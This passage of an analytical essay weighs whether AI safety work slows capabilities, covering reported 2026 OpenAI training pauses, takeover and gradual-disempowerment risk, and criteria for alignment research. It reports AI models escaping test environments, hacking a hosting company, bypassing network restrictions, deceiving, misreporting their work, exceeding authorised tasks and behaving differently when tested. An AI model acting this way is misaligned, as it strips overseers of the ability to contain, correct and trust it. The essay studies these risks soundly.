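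People who stress this difference accept that alignment research is a small branch of capabilities research if "capabilities" means usefulness. They add that solving some of the most important alignment problems may bring no early commercial reward. Their example is an AI that learns from rewards somewhat as people do. Its reward function, the rule that determines what counts as a reward, would act like hunger, pain and other drives in humans. Nobody knows which reward function would make such a system honest and kind. A company could build a very competent one without finding out, just as some people with little compassion can still do science or carry out complicated plans.

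A misaligned system of this kind would be profitable for as long as its owner could contain it. Suppose it earns $60 per task, and each task carries a one-in-a-billion chance that it escapes and causes $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1,000 per task. But if the firm can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, its own expected loss is only $10 per task. It still expects to make $50 per task, so its profits are no evidence that the system is safe.

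If this view is right, safety researchers should be wary of choosing projects by their commercial benefits. Companies already have a reason to solve the problems that make their products unreliable, and are likely to neglect those that matter only after containment fails. Supporters of a negative tax can reply that unusual ideas need money before anyone knows whether they will make a profit, as solar power did. That justifies early support for such ideas, but it doesn't show that the most important ones will be profitable.

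### What the pauses of 2026 slowed

Safety problems interrupted the development of leading models in 2026, which allows a rough check of both arguments. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

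These measures slowed growth in optimisation power more directly than growth in usefulness. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued. Customers kept the models they already had. OpenAI described the cost and the delays to frontier research as "great", although a company that wants to appear responsible has some reason to emphasise them.

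A second pause followed in September. During a training run on the 20th, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around the network restrictions and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then stopped training its most powerful models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

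The two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is probably about the most they could have delayed OpenAI's next models, leaving aside the longer hold on the largest run. The delay may have been shorter, because smaller-scale work continued in August and researchers could prepare experiments while they waited. If they ran those experiments quickly afterwards, they were using up a small overhang. Stricter rules may have a more lasting effect. OpenAI resumed training only after barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That restriction may make some experiments slower or impossible.

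The immediate cause of both pauses was an unsolved safety problem, which was that OpenAI could not reliably keep its agents inside their test environments. Safety work contributed to the September pause by detecting the breach, and then helped to end it. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training.

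Whether safety work slows AI or speeds it up therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Monitoring and repairs only delay a company that would otherwise have ignored the breach and kept training, but if a company refuses to train without adequate protection, the same repairs let it start again sooner.

The training delay that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus also held back future optimisation power rather than the usefulness of products already on sale, and the company's revenue still grew rapidly.

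### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI said on 28 September that it had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them first.

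GPT-6.1 Astra was also less prone to what OpenAI called "laziness", the tendency of its earlier models to sometimes give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI had described a similar problem in July, when a model built for long tasks kept looking for ways around the limits of its test environment, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

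Persistence adds to optimisation power, but it can make a model less useful if the model also oversteps its instructions. In the net-value model, suppose greater persistence raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, while unauthorised actions raise the average loss per failure from $400 to $1,000. For each task, the firm would then gain an average of $90 from successes, lose $100 from failures and pay $15 in costs. Its net loss per task would rise from $15 to $25, even though the system completes more tasks. These figures are invented, but they show how the same tests could give OpenAI both a safety reason and a commercial reason to hold the model back.

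OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra mainly slowed deployment. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so the training already done was not wasted. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, so customers still had a new model to buy, and the decision delayed OpenAI's release more than it slowed the industry.

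Safety tests and better alignment techniques can have opposite effects on a release date. OpenAI might have released the model in October without the tests and learned of its faults from customers. A better alignment technique might have let it make the model persistent and obedient and still release it on time. The decision depended on both the test results and how much misbehaviour OpenAI was willing to accept. It had released GPT-5.6 even though that model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended.

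Alignment and power don't always trade off against each other. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was more powerful than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared, depending on the day in October. It scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while GPT-6 Astra, the model customers already had, scored about 57, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The average cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00.

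The improvement in alignment is less clear. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, a problem similar to the poor reporting that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report, thezvi argues that similar scores may even mean alignment got worse. The new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

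GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to customers with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. The tests behind that rating include finding out why research experiments failed and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. The shelving kept a stronger product from customers for a few weeks but did not stop OpenAI from building a model that can help with AI research.

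## Which meaning matters for which risk, and the clearer terms proposed

The outcome one fears determines whether it matters more to delay a product or the model behind it. The main concern is optimisation power for someone who fears that a misaligned system will take over, and economic usefulness for someone who fears that people will slowly lose influence because employers and governments no longer need them.

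### Takeover by a misaligned system

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a detailed case for worrying about takeover. The systems that concern him have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy and persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
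- **Strategic awareness:** their model of the world is good enough to predict what they would gain from power, for example what would happen if they had more computing power or if people tried to switch them off.

The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request is planning in Carlsmith's sense only if it chooses the plan to further its own objective.

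Only tasks that bring power count towards advanced capability, so a translation system could earn billions without meeting the definition. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" for abilities such as planning and learning, and says he does not mean "optimization power" by it. But a system with all three properties would have a lot of optimisation power in Yudkowsky's sense.

Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking systems because other failures are easier to contain. A faulty system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when people intervene. Nuclear contamination, similarly, spreads but does not resist being cleaned up.

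Usefulness matters to the argument because it is the main reason to build such systems. Running a company or a scientific experiment involves choosing actions by their likely results, so a system that can do this is worth a lot. Companies may also build dangerous planners even if no customer wants them. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones.

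He is cautious about this step. People have often claimed that AI would need some human ability to do a human task, and he thinks such claims have a poor record. Self-driving cars, for example, manage without much understanding of what is going on around them. If planning and strategic awareness turned out not to be especially useful, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort".

A company could also assemble a planner from parts that do not plan. One system might propose business plans, another predict their earnings, and a third judge whether they are legal. None of these systems optimises for the company's profits, but the combination does. Testing each part alone could therefore miss the optimisation power of the whole.

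In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that systems of this kind would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a year later he raised this to more than 10%. He had put the chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070 at 65%, so his original estimate implies a risk of about 8% if they are feasible. He called the estimate "highly-unstable".

### A gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control even if no AI system sought power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force and workers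 would have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

This risk comes from AI that is cheaper or better than people, so the relevant meaning is economic usefulness. In the earlier net-value model, a firm kept an employee who earned it $70 per task because an AI with a 95% success rate earned only $60. Suppose the AI's running cost falls from $5 to $1, and the firm stops paying $10 for supervision without causing more failures. The AI now earns $74 per task, so the firm has a reason to replace the employee even though the AI can do nothing new. The firm has also removed a supervisor who might have objected to something the AI did. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms in this direction, because those that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind.

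Expectations can have a similar effect before AI is good enough to do the work. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will invest less in teaching it. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more attractive.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. If output grows to 1,000 and the workers' share falls to 10%, they receive 100 units. They are richer but have much less say in what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. If AI companies' demand for land and energy also doubles the price of necessities, the workers can afford about a sixth fewer necessities than they could originally. That would be the beginning of absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

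Making each system do what its owner intends would not solve this problem, because the owner may intend to replace workers. A technique that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of takeover but increase the risk of gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same route, from capable AI to widespread use to lost jobs, and concludes that much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs.

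Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In his view, societies notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it, so a long slide without serious opposition is implausible. The local opposition that helped to cancel data-centre projects in early 2026 is a small example. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that companies which profit from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion. Their reply explains how resistance could fail but does not show that it must. Jedlička does not claim that resistance would make the transition smooth. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

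### Whether intelligence brings power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the important question is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence (quoted in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*). According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that greater capability automatically leads to power, and so look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

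Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of directing it (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). If they are right, both takeover and gradual disempowerment are less likely. Their later post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many causal steps lie between a rise in capabilities and its effects on society, and that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI.

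The objection works best against people who infer optimisation power from test scores. Yudkowsky's measure is based on the outcomes a system achieves, so a brilliant model on a sealed computer has very little optimisation power over the outside world. However, a system may be able to get access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face, although hacking one company is a much smaller feat than governing a country.

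Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks intelligence brings power to groups more than to individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

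One reader uses this point to argue against Patel's conclusion. Developers can run thousands of copies of a model, and the copies might work together more closely than people do. A human group needs someone with authority to combine the talents of a physicist, a planner and a persuasive speaker, whereas every copy of one model could have all three talents. This is probably the best answer to the objection, because it explains how intelligence could lead to power without assuming that clever individuals usually rule. But it assumes that the copies share a goal, which nobody has shown.

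Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters more, since a system that was very good at it could win the trust and authority that Patel thinks power depends on. AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. Human forecasting improved when researchers identified unusually good forecasters, and again when better methods of combining forecasts appeared. The group grants that some comparisons of intelligence are unclear, such as Mozart with Einstein, but argues that a large enough gap between AI and people would be as clear as the gap between Mozart and a tree shrew.

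Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If he is right that scheming rarely brings power, usefulness deserves more attention, but it doesn't follow that advanced AI is safe.

### Ngo's criteria for alignment research

The proposals for clearer terms mostly concern research. Suppose a team builds an interpretability tool that shows what different parts of a network respond to during training. Safety researchers use it to look for signs of deception, and engineers use it to find out why training has stalled. Measuring how much more effective the tool makes its users, or whether it raises general capabilities in Hendrycks's sense, would not settle whether building it was alignment research.

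In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) recommends against sorting research by its effects, because they are too hard to foresee. For example, physicists who studied the motions of the stars ended up with laws for objects on Earth, and methods that help people find a model's mistakes can also produce better training data. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, since those who think alignment is very hard tend to consider most existing work useless or harmful.

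Ngo calls narrow work that is neither alignment nor capabilities research "applications research". If engineers used the tool only to repair a model that reads X-rays, they would be doing applications research. But the label leaves out the investment effect, which a narrow product can still have. For gradual disempowerment, applications research may be the most important kind, because a program that only does bookkeeping can still replace bookkeepers.

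Ngo uses two criteria to decide which research is valuable for alignment. The first is whether it focuses on the worst case, meaning rare but serious misbehaviour, especially when a model expects nobody to notice. He compares this to computer security, which is rarely done well unless a team makes it a priority. The second is whether it tries to understand the "cognition" inside a model rather than just its behaviour. Psychology made a similar change in the twentieth century, when researchers who had studied only rewards and responses began to study mental processes as well.

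He arranges research on a grid with these two criteria as its axes. Capabilities research lies near one corner, where engineers improve average performance, for instance by training larger networks. Alignment research, such as the mathematical theory of agents, lies near the opposite corner. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, is close to the alignment corner. It would also belong there when used to search for rare deception, but it would be near the capabilities corner when used to fix stalled training.

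The grid therefore explains why people disagree about the tool, since each side has a different use in mind. It doesn't help the team decide whether to publish, because both groups would download the same program. Ngo also admits that the placement of each field on the grid is subjective.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of this in a review of Ngo's post but changed both criteria and added two more. She would ask the following questions:

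- **Does the research explain underlying mechanisms?** A tool can look inside a network and still offer only a surface-level tip, such as "lower this setting and performance improves".
- **Is it robust?** A fragile method is good enough if people can repair each failure and try again, whereas a robust one is necessary if they cannot afford a single failure.
- **Does it cover people as well as AI?** Alignment concerns the relationship between the two, and people are often confused about what they want.
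- **Is it precise?** She prefers mathematical and, if possible, quantitative statements to informal ones.

The tool's two uses differ especially clearly on the question about robustness. Suppose the tool detects 99% of the faults it looks for. This is excellent for fixing training, because an engineer can repair whatever it misses. But if a model makes 100 independent attempts at deception, the tool has only a 37% chance of detecting them all. On the question about people, the tool does badly in either use because it provides no information about what people want.

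Kosoy's questions are more demanding than Ngo's criteria, but she does not say how much weight each should carry. This makes it unclear how to compare a precise theory that ignores people with a vague one that includes them, since each would pass one test and fail another. She also suggests saving the parts of a theory that allow people to build agents for last, though she thinks this may no longer be practical if time is short.

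### Improving existing models or finding new kinds

*Deconfusing capabilities vs alignment* proposes distinguishing between improving an existing "paradigm" and discovering a new one. Under that distinction, the team would ask what the engineers might find with the tool. Using it to choose better settings for a training run would improve an existing kind of model, but the effect could be far larger if it helped them find a general principle or a new model design. The post describes a hypothetical case in which an interpretability team publishes a result that could improve models, and the rest of the field then rushes to use interpretability and finds that it works better than the old methods.

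This helps more than Ngo's grid does in deciding what to publish, because it separates a convenient repair tool from a possible breakthrough. It also raises the question of how soon others would have made the same discovery.

But the boundary between the two categories is unclear. The post counts scaling laws, which predict how performance changes with a model's size and training, as a possible new-paradigm discovery even when researchers apply them to existing designs. Small improvements can also add up to a large one. Twelve successive gains of 10% make training about 3.1 times as efficient, which is roughly the yearly gain from better algorithms in recent years.

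The split also does not show whether an improvement raises optimisation power or usefulness. A new design might halve the cost of running a chatbot without improving its planning, while a routine change to training might let an agent work reliably for much longer.

### Capabilities that help safety research

Others want to speed up some capabilities. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests accelerating helpful capabilities relative to dangerous ones, such as the ability to explain how to make biological weapons. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expects people to hand over more and more decisions as AI improves, and argues that they should hand over safety work to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. The plan is to do this well before AI passes more dangerous milestones. One skill that would help is reasoning about questions with no checkable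 answer, such as whether an alignment plan is sound.

The team with the interpretability tool would then have to compare how much the tool speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up everything else. Suppose AI could automate safety research in four years and seize power in five. That leaves one year in which AI can do the safety work but can't yet seize power. The table shows three possible effects of the tool, with invented figures.

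| Effect of the tool | AI can do safety research | AI could seize power | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 5 years | 12 months |
| It mainly helps safety research | 3 years | 4.5 years | 18 months |
| It helps all AI research equally | 3 years | 4 years | 12 months |

In the second row, the tool gives AI systems six more months to work on safety before the danger arrives, but people who need time to pass laws, raise money or campaign for a pause have six months less. In the third row, those people lose a year and the safety work gains no time.

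Critics think the third row may be closer to the truth, because the same weaknesses in current models hold back both safety research and other AI research. These models are unreliable when nobody can check the answer, and they reason poorly about messy conceptual problems. Fixing either weakness would help an AI plan experiments of any kind. Asking a model to reason step by step once looked like a simple way to get better answers, but it later contributed to the development of reasoning models. Critics accept that philosophical skill may be more useful for alignment than for other research, but they doubt that anyone can train it without improving reasoning more widely.

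The critics also say that some of the arguments for this work conflict. Supporters sometimes say that these skills are neglected and easy to improve, but also that outsiders cannot speed up AI much because companies have already found the easy improvements. If the skills are also useful for ordinary AI research, these claims can't both be true.

Trust is a separate problem, because an AI that is excellent at alignment research could still give people misleading results if it is dishonest or tells them what they want to hear. Critics therefore suggest working directly on honesty and on the problem of models that behave differently during tests. They expect research skill to improve anyway as models become more capable, but are less confident that trustworthiness will.

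Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, has since argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that automated alignment research helps a great deal, because safety work takes time and developers may not have enough. But he also argues for restraint in developing capabilities, since each generation of AI has to leave people enough time to make the next one safe.
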